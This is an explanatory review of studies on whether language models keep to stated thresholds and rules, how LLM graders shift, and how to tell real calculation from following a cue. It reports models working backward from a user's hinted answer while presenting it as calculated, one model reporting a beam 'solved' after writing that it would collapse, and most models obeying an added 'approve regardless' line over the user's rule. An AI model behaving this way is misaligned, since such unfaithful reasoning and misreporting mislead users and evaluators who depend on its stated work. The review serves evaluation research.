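Some of this is sensible, since a person would also make smaller increases when there was less room, and nobody can raise 89% by 40 points. Tabach didn't run the test with people, and chose the order of the words without checking it against people's judgments, so the results can't show how far the model departs from ordinary usage. It is harder to defend a reading in which "drastically" calls for action at 89% and a slightly weaker word calls for none. The experiment measured amounts rather than yes-or-no decisions, but if a model reads "risen significantly"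 in the same way, the size of the rise that triggers a flag will depend on the account's earlier rate, and the person who wrote the rule won't know how.

### Strict and lenient graders

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, for example by asking whether an answer tells the patient to see a doctor. If the answer only hints at this, the grader has to decide how much evidence is enough. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied this *evidence threshold* in the grader's instructions. The conservative version told the grader to count a requirement as met only if the answer directly showed it. The permissive version also allowed reasonable support from the answer as a whole, and the neutral version did not mention a threshold.

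Zhang and colleagues measured how consistent verdicts were across the three versions. In seven of eight settings, graders that gave a score from 0 to 10 were more stable than graders that answered true or false. But the comparison favours scores. A true-or-false verdict that changes counts as a complete failure, whereas scores of 4, 5 and 6 under the three versions count as 80% stable, even though they turn a fail into a pass if the pass mark is 5. High stability also isn't always good, because a grader that ignored its instructions would be perfectly stable.

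*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) avoids this problem by testing whether a model changes its verdicts when a policy becomes stricter and keeps them when only the wording changes, as a good grader should. Four small models graded records of AI agents' actions against a safety policy. The strict policy used phrases such as "must not" and "any violation", and the lenient one used "should avoid" and "clear and significant violations". Switching from strict to lenient changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. The graders therefore responded to the policy and moved their cut-off in the right direction.

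Weng and colleagues found that rewriting a policy without changing its meaning altered up to 9.1% of graders' verdicts, beyond the changes that occurred when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Their figures show that graders react much more strongly to real changes than to cosmetic ones, despite the paper's conclusion that the reactions are comparable. The percentages would probably be lower in ordinary use, because human annotators disagree on half the cases sampled from the main collection, compared with about a tenth of the full collection. Still, an agent may fail one safety test and pass another because of where the policy places an exception.

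Graders differ in strictness even when they are given the correct answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark 600 answers to very hard questions, with the right answer in the prompt. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, accuracy averaged 96.5% and never fell below 92.7%. They defined *leniency* as the share of a grader's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. A long, detailed prompt made the graders stricter but not noticeably more accurate than a short one. Leniency was 81.3% with the short prompt and 52.4% with the long one. An average grader made about 21 errors, so this amounts to roughly 17 wrong acceptances and 4 wrong rejections with the short prompt, and 11 and 10 with the long one.

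The choice of model mattered more. Under every prompt, at least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were wrong acceptances. On the 124 answers on which nearly all graders agreed, every error by GPT-5.5 was a wrong rejection. Few verdicts are affected when accuracy is this high, but a developer who trains a model with such a grader will reward a different kind of mistake depending on the grader.

Something unrelated to the case can also shift a grader's threshold. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three models to look for errors in correct solutions to mathematics problems, so every reported error was a false alarm. Some prompts began with an earlier exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a solution to a different problem. These prompts led to fewer false alarms than prompts that began with an unrelated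 exchange of the same length. The reduction appeared in all 15 combinations of model and wording and ranged from 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points.

When Mazaheri and Mazaheri added solutions with real mistakes, they found that the criterion had moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations. The models' ability to detect errors, measured by d′, showed no reliable change in any, although the test was less sensitive to changes in d′. The shift towards leniency helped here because the models had been too strict. Ministral-3-14B, for example, reported errors in 69% of the correct solutions. But the same shift would harm a grader that was already too lenient, and a developer might not think to look for it. In one of the three models, an explicit instruction to be lenient lowered false alarms by 1.8 points, which could be chance, while the earlier exchange lowered them by 3.6.

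## Stated thresholds: whether a model keeps to the rule

A stated cut-off fixes the number a model should use, but the model still has to apply it. The number may come from a *user's rule* in the prompt, such as "flag an account if more than 3% of its payments came back". It may come from the *model's own rule*, which the model states when asked how it decides. Or it may come from a *coded rule*, a line of a program such as "rate > 0.03", which a computer applies the same way every time.

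A model that states its own rule lacks *consistency* if the rule changes from one case to the next, and lacks *faithfulness* if its decisions don't match the rule it stated. Suppose two models look at four accounts, one at a time. For each account, each model states the return rate above which it would flag the account, then decides whether to flag it.

| Return rate | Model A's stated limit | Model A's decision | Model B's stated limit | Model B's decision |
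|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | Don't flag | 1% | Flag |
| 3.5% | 3% | Don't flag | 3% | Flag |
| 4% | 3% | Don't flag | 5% | Don't flag |
| 6% | 3% | Flag | 7% | Don't flag |

Model A's stated limit is the same every time, but its decisions break that limit for two accounts. They fit a cut-off between 4% and 6%. Model B's decisions always follow the limit it has just stated, but it flags the two best accounts and clears the two worst because its limit rises faster than the return rate. This is an extreme case of threshold drift. A test that only compared each decision with the limit stated beside it would give Model B a perfect score.

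### How much red makes an apple red

Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, measured both properties. They coloured between 0 and 100% of outline drawings of 220 objects and 25 simple shapes, in 13 steps. Some objects had their usual colour, such as a red ant, and others an unusual one, such as a blue strawberry, while the shapes have no usual colour. Five models that accept images named the colour of each object and stated what share of an object's pixels must have a colour for the object to count as that colour. An answer was faithful if the model named the colour when the coloured share was at or above its stated threshold and said "white" when it was below. Nobody can say how much red makes an apple red, so the test measures only whether a model keeps to its own rule.

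GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases when objects had their usual colour. For one apple, it set a threshold of 50%, noted that the pixels were "predominantly white", and still answered "red". Opus 5 similarly reported a beam as "solved" after writing that it would collapse. The 60% figure seems to apply only to the levels of colouring where the model did worst, because every model kept to its rule close to 100% of the time on blank and fully coloured drawings.

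The table gives a broader measure, the average gap in percentage points between how often a model named the colour and how often its own rule required it. The drift slope is how many points the stated threshold rises for each extra point of colour in the image.

| Model | Drift slope, usual colours | Drift slope, shapes | Gap, usual colours | Gap, shapes | Estimates of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
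| GPT-5 | 0.033 | 0.053 | 21 | 15 | Too high |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.129 | 25 | 12 | Close |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.128 | 0.181 | 9 | 6 | Close |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.190 | 0.240 | 28 | 15 | Too high |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.277 | 0.189 | 33 | 23 | Too high |

GPT-5's threshold rose by only about 3 points between a blank drawing and a fully coloured one. The thresholds of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B drifted most, with slopes of 0.19 to 0.28. Models that changed their rule more did not always break it more often. GPT-5-mini hardly changed its rule for objects in their usual colours but often broke it, as Model A did. Opus 4.6 changed its rule more than GPT-5-mini did, yet followed it better than any other model.

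Drift of this size also does less harm than Model B's. Qwen3.5-9B stated a threshold of about 30% for blank drawings of objects with their usual colours. If x is the share of the object with colour, its stated threshold is roughly 30 + 0.277x, which x reaches at 30 / (1 − 0.277), or about 41%. A model that followed this moving rule perfectly would call everything below 41% white and everything above it coloured, as it would with a fixed cut-off. Decisions only reverse, as Model B's do, when the slope is above 1. The harm from a smaller slope is that a user who is told "30%" for one image and "50%" for another can't tell that the model would switch at 41%.

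The slopes in the table are averages over four versions of the test, which differed in when the model stated its rule. In the version where the model stated its rule before seeing the image, the drift necessarily disappeared, because a model can't adjust its threshold to an image it hasn't seen. This result therefore doesn't show that the model followed the rule any better. When Qwen3.5-9B gave the rule and the colour in a single reply about the image, its slope for usual colours was 0.54.

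Opus 4.6's answers about an apple that was 10% red varied with the order in which it saw the image, set a threshold and named the colour. When it set the threshold with the image in view, it chose 30% and called the apple red. When it set the threshold before seeing the image, it chose 65% and called the apple white. When it named the colour first, it said white and then gave a threshold of 75%.

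### Poor eyesight or strong associations

A model might break its rule because it misjudges how much of the drawing has colour. Nemitz and colleagues checked this by separately asking the models what percentage of the pixels had the colour. GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.6 came close to the true figures, so poor estimates probably don't explain GPT-5-mini's many violations. The other three models guessed too high, which could explain some of their violations. Asking separately also can't show which estimate a model relied on when it named the colour. Opus 4.6's estimates for the apple with 10% red ranged from "10-15%" to "30-40%", depending on the version of the test.

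The difference between objects and shapes is stronger evidence that something other than perception affects the models' answers. All five models kept to their rules less well for objects in their usual colours than for shapes. Drawings of objects have more lines, but a difference of 5 to 32 percentage points remained after Nemitz and colleagues allowed for that. Four of the five models also named a colour for 15% to 25% of the completely blank objects, usually the object's real-life colour, but never did this for shapes. They seem to have based their answers partly on the usual colours of objects such as apples.

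That account does not easily explain the blue strawberry. The models also broke their rules more often for objects in unusual colours, and knowing that strawberries are red is no reason to call a mostly white one blue. Nemitz and colleagues suggest that recognising the object is enough to make its known colour compete with the visible evidence and the rule. This might explain why the answers become less reliable, but not why they favour blue.

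### Whether people kept to their rules

Nemitz and colleagues also ran the test with 173 people and concluded that people, unlike the models, are faithful to their rules. Each person judged 90 images and used a slider to state a threshold, either before or after judging them. Those who stated it first chose 60% on average but switched from "white" to the colour at about 33%. Those who stated it last chose 52% and had switched at about 26%.

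People kept to their own rules poorly by the measure applied to the models. When half of an object had colour, only about 30% of their answers matched their stated thresholds, which is no better than GPT-5-mini at its worst. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to overestimate how much of a scene a colour fills. A person may sincerely apply a 60% rule to an area that looks 60% coloured but is actually less.

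The explanation is plausible, but the earlier research that Nemitz and colleagues cite found overestimates of only 10% to 20%. Even if those are percentage points, an area of 33% would look like 43% to 53%, which is short of 60%. Unlike the models, the participants never had to estimate coverage, so the size of their misjudgement in this test is unknown.

Two further results are weaker evidence for the claim than they seem. People's answers matched the cut-offs of 33% and 26% more than 80% of the time, but those cut-offs come from the same answers, so a good match shows that people used a fairly steady cut-off, not that they used the one they stated. The people who stated a rule first had a higher stated threshold (by 8 points) and a higher applied one (by 7 points). This suggests the question influenced their judgments, though it may simply have made them more careful. These group averages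 don't show whether a person who stated a higher threshold than others also applied a higher one.

People clearly differed from the models in that they treated apples, blue strawberries and pentagons alike. The study is good evidence that people's cut-offs don't depend on what the drawing shows, but weaker evidence that people know what their cut-offs are.

### Rules that models kept

Other experiments found much better rule-keeping. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) had GPT-4 work out the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy" from labelled examples of objects that differed in size, colour and shape. The hidden rule might be "blue or small". Before labelling each new set of objects, GPT-4 wrote out the rule it had inferred. The researchers turned these rules into code, and the code's labels matched GPT-4's own for 96.3% of the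 objects, and for 95.5% in a sample of harder rules, such as "the same shape as a yellow object".

The rule GPT-4 followed so closely was often wrong. By the end, it had found a rule equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of the simpler problems and in none of the harder ones. It could also state a new rule for every set, so the 96.3% measures faithfulness rather than consistency, although Loo and colleagues call it consistency. Having to state the rule may also have made its labels slightly less accurate. On the last quarter of the objects in the simpler problems, GPT-4's accuracy was 98.7% when it only labelled and 93.4% when it also stated its rule.

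Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested whether models keep to a user's rule under emotional pressure. Eight models decided loan applications, grade appeals, and requests for priority in emergency care. In one case, the rule required a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant had 672. Some prompts added a vivid story of hardship, and others added an unrelated passage of the same length, such as one about a botanical garden. Across all cases, the story changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

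A model that rejected everyone would also show no change, so Chun and Elkins altered the facts too, for example by raising the score from 672 to 700. The models then gave the new correct decision 82.2% of the time. They did worst in two grade appeals that depended on whether the student's documents were good enough, with rates of only 44% and 55%. In the financial and medical cases, which compare a number with a limit, the rate was 97% to 100%. Three of the models got every decision right even with unusual limits, such as a credit score of 723, so they had not just memorised common ones.

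The models kept to the rule when given a story, but when the researchers added a line telling them to approve regardless, seven of the eight did. The story may also have swayed the models where the rule was vague. In an appeal that depended on whether the student had made "substantial progress", approvals were 8.2 points higher with the story, though this figure is based on so few replies that it could be chance.

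### A stated threshold that hardly mattered

The loan cases rarely changed the limit itself. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, varied the threshold systematically with 12 versions of small open models. Moon prompted each model to answer a trivia question only if its probability of being right was above a threshold t. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and declining to answer t, so declining was better whenever the probability was below t.

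At a threshold of 75%, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions the models declined from 20% to 91%. With this line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased the share, but it fell by 0.8 points, so the models were responding to the suggested phrase and not to the threshold.

Moon also found a way to detect broken rules without knowing how confident a model is. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 50%, its probability of being right must be below 50%, so it should also decline at 90%. Without the extra line, on up to 40% of questions, a model made a combination of decisions that no fixed level of confidence could justify.

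Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain the failure. In another test, Moon gave the models both the threshold and the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Comparing a probability with a threshold is the same kind of task as comparing 672 with 680, and two of the models that Chun and Elkins tested, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, are about as small as Moon's. Perhaps small models can follow a familiar type of rule, such as a minimum credit score, without being able to compare arbitrary numbers on request.

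Stronger models keep to a stated threshold more consistently. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, expressed the same cut-off in three ways. A model had to act if the probability of an event was above 33%, to treat missing the event as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to act if it would accept a bet on the event at 2:1 odds. All three should lead to the same decisions. The cases included whether to test a patient for kidney disease and whether to vote out a player in a game of hidden roles. The researchers inferred the model's degree of belief in each case from its answers to other prompts, then looked at where its decisions changed. The most capable models behaved much as if they had one belief and one cut-off, however the prompt expressed it. In weaker models, the cut-off could shift with the form of the instruction.

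Stating the threshold in the prompt can also distort the estimate that the model compares with it. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), models reviewed code, reported a probability and decided whether to accept or reject. When the prompt contained the threshold, a Mistral model reported exactly that value as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases, compared with none of 80 without it. It rejected the code in all 37 cases, as the rule required when the two numbers were equal, but the estimates look copied. Two of the other three models never did this, and the third did so only occasionally.

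### The same rule in other words

If a model follows a rule, rewording the rule without changing its meaning shouldn't affect how often the model complies. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of an exact length, which a program can check. Eleven models complied 49.2% of the time when told "Answer using exactly N words", where N was between 5 and 12. The rate was 12.2 percentage points lower with "Your answer should have no length other than N words". Five people read both instructions, and all five understood each to require exactly N words.

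Other wordings lowered compliance more. "Use no word count except N" lowered it by 30.5 points and changed which model came first. A positive sentence that put the number at the end also lowered compliance, by 18.2 points in a test with nine models, so the 30.5-point drop doesn't show that models struggle with negative instructions. When the rule was to reply only in a strict data format, the version with "avoid" did best, at 20.6% compared with 13.1% for the positive version.

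The rule is hard to follow partly because a model has to plan a sentence of exactly eight words while writing it. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the "avoid" wording lowered the score by only 8.8 points. A wording effect therefore doesn't prove that the model interpreted the limit differently. It may have made less effort to meet the same limit, or planned its sentence worse.

Wording also affects judgments that involve no counting. Three of the four graders tested by Weng and colleagues leaned towards "safe" when the policy listed the conditions for a safe verdict before those for an unsafe one.

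### Why the results differ

The models that kept to their rules mostly had an easy comparison to make, because the prompt stated the relevant fact, such as a credit score of 672 or the description "medium blue rectangle". In the colour study, the model had to estimate the value from an image. This difference can't fully explain the results, since GPT-5-mini estimated coverage well and Moon's models failed even when given both numbers.

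Whether a model keeps to the rule also seems to depend on what competes with it. The strong association between apples and red bears directly on the question the model has to answer, while a story about hardship has no bearing on whether 672 is below 680. An instruction to approve regardless directly contradicts the rule, and seven of eight models followed that instruction.

The rule may also have more influence when it is in the model's context as the model decides. GPT-4 stated its rule for "wudsy" immediately before applying it. By contrast, *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) asked four models to describe their safety policies, then tested them in new conversations where the descriptions didn't appear. The models' behaviour matched their stated policies in an average of about 25% to 80% of the cases that could be scored, depending on the model, and models that claimed to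 make no exceptions often made some. The most consistent model, o4-mini, gave no testable policy for 29% of the topics, and its score leaves those out. One of the four models also sorted the policies into types, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

The rule's visibility alone can't explain the gap between 96.3% and these lower figures, because safety policies are vaguer than rules about coloured shapes. A model can also break a rule that is in view, as GPT-5-mini did when it called its apple red just after stating the 50% threshold. To isolate the effect of visibility, a test would have to give a model the same cases twice, once with its stated rule still in the conversation and once without it.

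### Moving the cut-off into code

A more dependable remedy is to have the model write the rule as a program and let the program make the decisions. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) did this in *ARGOS* for cloud monitoring systems, which must raise an alarm when a measurement such as memory use behaves abnormally. They first tested an existing system that uses a language model to find the anomalies directly. Ten runs on the same data gave ten different results. Four runs partly detected one of the three real anomalies, and a majority vote among the ten would have found none.

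In Argos, the model uses labelled past data to write a detection rule in Python, with comments that explain it. The rule then runs without the model, so the same data always produce the same alarms. An engineer who gets a false alarm can read the line that caused it and change the threshold.

A fixed threshold isn't necessarily the right one. A common rule flags a value if it lies more than a set number of standard deviations from the average. Gu and colleagues tried three cut-offs on two measurements. The table gives the results as F1 scores. False alarms and missed anomalies both lower the score, and a perfect score is 1.

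| Rule | Measurement with sudden spikes | Measurement with a lasting rise |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| More than 3 standard deviations | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| More than 5 standard deviations | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Rule written by the model for that measurement | 0.99 | 0.91 |

All three cut-offs are perfectly reproducible, including the one that scores 0.01. For the lasting rise, the form of the rule mattered more than the cut-off. None of the three cut-offs works well, probably because a long rise also raises the average and standard deviation that the rule uses. The model's rule for this measurement instead raises an alarm if a value differs by more than 20% from the average of recent values, or if a short recent average differs by more than 20% from a longer one.

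A cut-off stated in standard deviations also moves by design. If the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, "more than 3" means above 65 or below 35. If the standard deviation is 10, it means above 80 or below 20. Whether this is a sensible adjustment or threshold drift depends on whether the data's ordinary variation should affect the decision, which the program can't determine.

The rules that the model wrote from a single request scored an average of 0.129 across the measurements in one public collection, compared with 0.819 for the best conventional system, and 4.8% of the programs contained syntax errors. Argos therefore repairs each program, tests it on labelled data, and keeps the best of several candidates. It can also combine the rules with an existing detector, so that the rules only correct the detector's mistakes.

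This selection depends on people, who must label the past anomalies and decide how to score a rule that catches an incident late or only in part. In an example from Gu and colleagues, one set of made-up alarms scores 0.36, 0.57, 0.80 or 1.00 under four common methods. A different method could lead Argos to keep a different rule. Engineers must also notice when the workload has changed and the old rule no longer fits.

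A threshold applied by a program also needs accurate estimates to work with. Moon had a program apply the threshold to the models' estimates of their own accuracy, after correcting those estimates using questions with known answers. Raising the threshold could then never lead to more answers. But when the correction came from one collection of trivia questions and the test from another, the program scored worse at a threshold of 75% than the models did when they could simply write "I abstain". The program still applied the threshold exactly, but the correction probably did not fit the new questions.

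## How to tell calculation from following a cue

Suppose a prompt contains the 200 payment records and a note giving the return rate as 3.5%, and a model correctly answers "flag". The model may have counted the returned payments, compared the rate in the note with 3%, or relied on a rough impression that "returned" appears often. All three methods lead to the same answer, so the answer is almost no evidence of which one the model used.

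A useful test needs cases in which the possible processes lead to different answers. When the note is accurate, more correct answers do little to distinguish a model that counts from one that copies the note. If the counter is right 98% of the time and the copier always is, 50 correct answers in a row are only 2.7 times as likely from the copier. If the note instead gives a wrong rate of 2.5%, the counter still answers "flag" 98% of the time and the copier perhaps 1% of the time, so a single "flag" favours counting by 98 to 1.

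Mirtaheri and Belkin (*Catching rationalization in the act*, 2026) call a model's answer to a hinted question *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted option and *aligned* if it would have chosen that option anyway. The two look identical in a single reply, so a researcher needs either a run without the hint or evidence from inside the model to tell them apart.

### Evidence from inside a model

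A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and small units called neurons respond to patterns and make some outputs more likely. In *activation patching*, researchers store a unit's activity from one prompt and insert it while the model processes another. If the answer changes, the unit had a causal role in producing it.

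In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues used this technique on four models that answered arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" without written steps. In Llama3-8B, they found a set of components that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on their measure. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for the arithmetic, and most of these responded to a simple numerical pattern. One, for example, was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180.

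Several rough patterns can together identify one number. The only numbers between 150 and 180 that end in 8 are 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. In the model, each neuron makes the answers that fit its pattern slightly more likely, rather than eliminating the others, and the model gives the answer with the most support. Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics*.

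The researchers tested the explanation by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. In a stricter test, they switched off the neurons whose patterns fitted a particular sum. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated patterns, so the patterns did predict which neurons a sum depended on. But the researchers defined the patterns themselves, and the models they studied read a number like 226 as a single unit. A model that reads digits separately might work differently.

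Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for heuristic neurons in three small Llama models when the same calculation appeared in symbols, in Python code or in a word problem. Llama-3-8B got 97% of multiplications right in code but only 65% in word problems, although many of the important neurons were the same. Copying the activity of the shared neurons from a format where the model succeeded to one where it failed corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. A failure in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the method. The high correction rate may be misleading, though, because the copied activity comes from layers where the answer is already starting to form, so some of it may transfer the answer itself.

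*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of Claude 3.5 Haiku working backward from a hint. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, a figure it had reached internally by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the internal features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.76, so a reader could easily have taken 0.8 for a calculated approximation.

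The researchers then varied the suggested answer. On the cosine problem, the model's reasoning always arrived at the user's suggestion. On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate, it always reached the correct answer. This test doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the influences in a simplified copy of the model before testing them in the original. They report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it didn't reveal why the model used the hint. The example shows that a model can work backwards from a hint, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

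A model that can calculate correctly can still check an answer by other means. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, gave four small models solutions containing errors such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." All four could add 5 and 8 correctly. Yet Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only 12% of these cases correctly, compared with about 60% when either the equation's result or the final answer was wrong, but not both. Attention heads in the middle layers compared those two numbers with each other, and the correct sum appeared only in later layers. Feeding information from a late layer back into an early one raised accuracy by about 81 percentage points.

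Comparing two numbers is a good check if one of them is known to be right. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 40 × 14 / 20 = 28. The model checked each attempt by attending to the target in the prompt, and disabling as few as three attention heads stopped the checking. The same kind of comparison fails in the example of Jane's apples because neither number there is reliable.

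Mirtaheri and Belkin tested whether a model's internal activity can show that it is about to follow a hint. They trained classifiers, called *probes*, on the activity of three small open models, using replies that didn't mention the hint. Probes applied before a model began reasoning predicted a switch to the hinted option about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading all the reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

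Other probes could recover which option the hint had named, and in two of the models they were right more than 86% of the time, even when the model had not followed the hint. So finding a cue inside a model doesn't show that the cue determined the answer, which is why the patching and suppression experiments are stronger evidence.

A model may also follow a cue at one point in a chain of reasoning and not at another. In *First Heuristic Then Rational* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2024), models had to solve problems about how many apples each person has by picking the relevant sentence at each step. The researchers supplied the correct steps so far, then recorded whether the model chose the relevant sentence or a misleading one, such as a sentence about "Judy's mother" when the question was about Judy. Models chose the misleading sentence more often when more steps remained. This pattern was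 clearest in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues suggest that the models could plan only a few steps ahead and relied on surface cues when the answer was further away. The models are old, but the result is a reason not to judge a chain of reasoning by its last steps, which may be sound even if the model followed a cue at the start.

### Whether many heuristics make an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues argue that the models they studied have no real algorithm for arithmetic, because their collection of patterns doesn't work for every sum. That depends partly on how the patterns combine. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path inside it estimates that the sum is near 92 and another works out that it ends in 5. Together these give 95. (When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school.)

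This method combines two partial answers by choosing the number with the right last digit that is closest to the estimate. It always works if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. If the estimate were 88, the method would give 85, because 85 is 3 away and 95 is 7 away. When the estimate misses the true sum by slightly more than 5, the answer should be off by exactly 10, an error a researcher could look for in a model's wrong answers.

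Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, do find an algorithm, in two of the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied and a close relative of a third. They report that the models represent a number *a* by its size and by its position on several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

On the circle with T = 10, 36 lies six tenths of the way round and 59 lies nine tenths. Adding them gives one and a half turns, which ends at five tenths, so the last digit is 5. The other circles and the size narrow down the rest of the answer. When the researchers replaced GPT-J's internal version of a number with this formula, the formula kept about 86% of the original's effect on addition. It did less well for multiplication by 1.5 and for integer division, so the models probably use something else there as well.

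Both accounts can explain what individual neurons do, but they differ on whether a compact rule governs how the neurons combine. For example, a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be one heuristic among many or the part of the clock that reads off the last digit. The errors don't settle whether there is such a rule. GPT-J gets only 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 right, so it is not doing explicit computation in the strict sense. But Nikankin and colleagues found that there were still plenty of matching neurons when the answer was wrong, and that these neurons gave the right answer too little support. A model that carried out a sound algorithm imprecisely would show the same pattern.

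For someone evaluating a model, the range of inputs on which it works matters more than whether its method is called an algorithm or a bag of heuristics. If heuristics gave the right count for every list of up to 200 payments, they would serve a bank as well as an algorithm for lists of that length. But the bank could not assume that they also worked for 2,000 payments, as it could with a program that counts records.

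### Tests that need only the answers

Most people who use a model can't inspect its internal workings, but they can change the prompt. Several simple changes help distinguish calculation from following a cue, though each misses something that another has to test.

The most direct test is to put a *false feature* next to intact raw data, as in the example with the false rate of 2.5%. A model may still give a wrong answer without using the note, for example by miscounting 7 returned payments as 6, so the test also needs accounts far from the limit, where a small miscount doesn't change the answer. It should also state the false rate once in some prompts and twice in others, because the models that accepted Jane's 16 apples would probably be more likely to rely on a false number that agrees with another false number.

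Removing the raw records shows whether the model needed them. If a model given a false rate gives the same answers with and without the records, it was probably ignoring them. High accuracy with only the true rate is much weaker evidence of this, because even an ideal reader would need nothing else to answer correctly.

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, used removal to detect memorised answers. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, without tools, tables of labelled examples and asked it to label new rows. In one test they removed every example of one class, then asked about rows from that class. A model that learns only from the prompt can't predict a class that has no examples there, and all eight conventional methods scored zero. Claude recovered the original labels almost perfectly on two well-known datasets, so it must have memorised them in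 training. The weakness of removal is that it can make a prompt look odd or incomplete, and a model may then guess or decline to answer.

If the supplied information includes both a number and a verdict, separate prompts are needed to test the effect of each. The beam and disk experiments did not separate these effects, because their reference sheets contained both. In the payment example, some prompts would give only "return rate 3.5%" and others only "above the limit". A third group would pair a true rate with a false verdict. All the prompts should include the records, so that the model can check the note against them.

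Finding a cue and combining data are also different abilities. When Garnelo and Czarnecki added a column of correct answers to their tables, Claude found and copied the answers almost without error, even among as many as 60 other columns. Without that column, it did worse as the number of columns grew. Good performance on a long prompt that contains the answer is therefore not evidence that the model can work out the answer from the other data.

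*Asking for the calculation separately* tests whether the model could have done it. If the model can't count the returned payments but still makes the right decision, something else must have produced the decision. If it can count them, it still may not have done so when deciding, just as some models that could add 5 and 8 accepted 16. Asking for the count in the same reply as the decision doesn't show whether the model would have counted anyway, because the request itself may cause it to count.

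Every test also needs *valid cases*, which here are accounts the bank should not flag, to catch a model that treats any note as a warning. Twenty valid accounts are too few to rule out false alarms, because a model that flags none of them could still have a false alarm rate of up to 16%.

Finally, the designer should check whether *surface inputs*, such as prompt length, predict the right answer. If the records use the words "paid" and "returned", accounts with more returned payments have longer prompts, and a model could score well from length alone. One way to measure this is to compare random pairs of accounts, one that deserves a flag and one that doesn't, and count how often the first has the longer prompt. A share of 50% means length is useless as a cue, and 100% means length is enough to tell the two kinds of account apart. The same measure can show whether length predicts the *model's*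 answers. It can only detect cues that somebody thought to measure, and the model may be using a different one.

### Recovering a cut-off from the answers

A sweep over return rates reveals a model's implicit threshold. The answers may not all switch at one point, so the designer records how often the model says yes at each rate and summarises the results with a logistic curve:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − θ)/σ)).

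Here *s* is the value that varies, θ is the cut-off at which the model answers yes half the time, and σ measures how gradually its answers shift from no to yes around θ. The model answers yes 73% of the time at one σ above θ and 27% of the time at one σ below.

Suppose a model flags 4 of 20 accounts with a return rate of 3% and 17 of 20 with a rate of 4%. The equation can be rearranged as

ln(P / (1 − P)) = (s − θ)/σ.

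The left side is ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39 at a rate of 3% and ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 at 4%. It rises by 3.12 over one percentage point, so σ = 1/3.12 = 0.32 percentage points. It reaches zero at θ = 3 + 1.39 × 0.32 = 3.44%. With more than two levels, a computer finds the θ and σ that make all the observed answers most likely.

This θ is close to the right place, since the decision should change somewhere between 3% and 3.5%, but σ is too large. The share of yes answers rises from 5% to 95% between about 2.5% and 4.4%, so for many accounts in that range the decision depends partly on chance. If the model counted perfectly, it would switch all at once, and σ would shrink towards zero.

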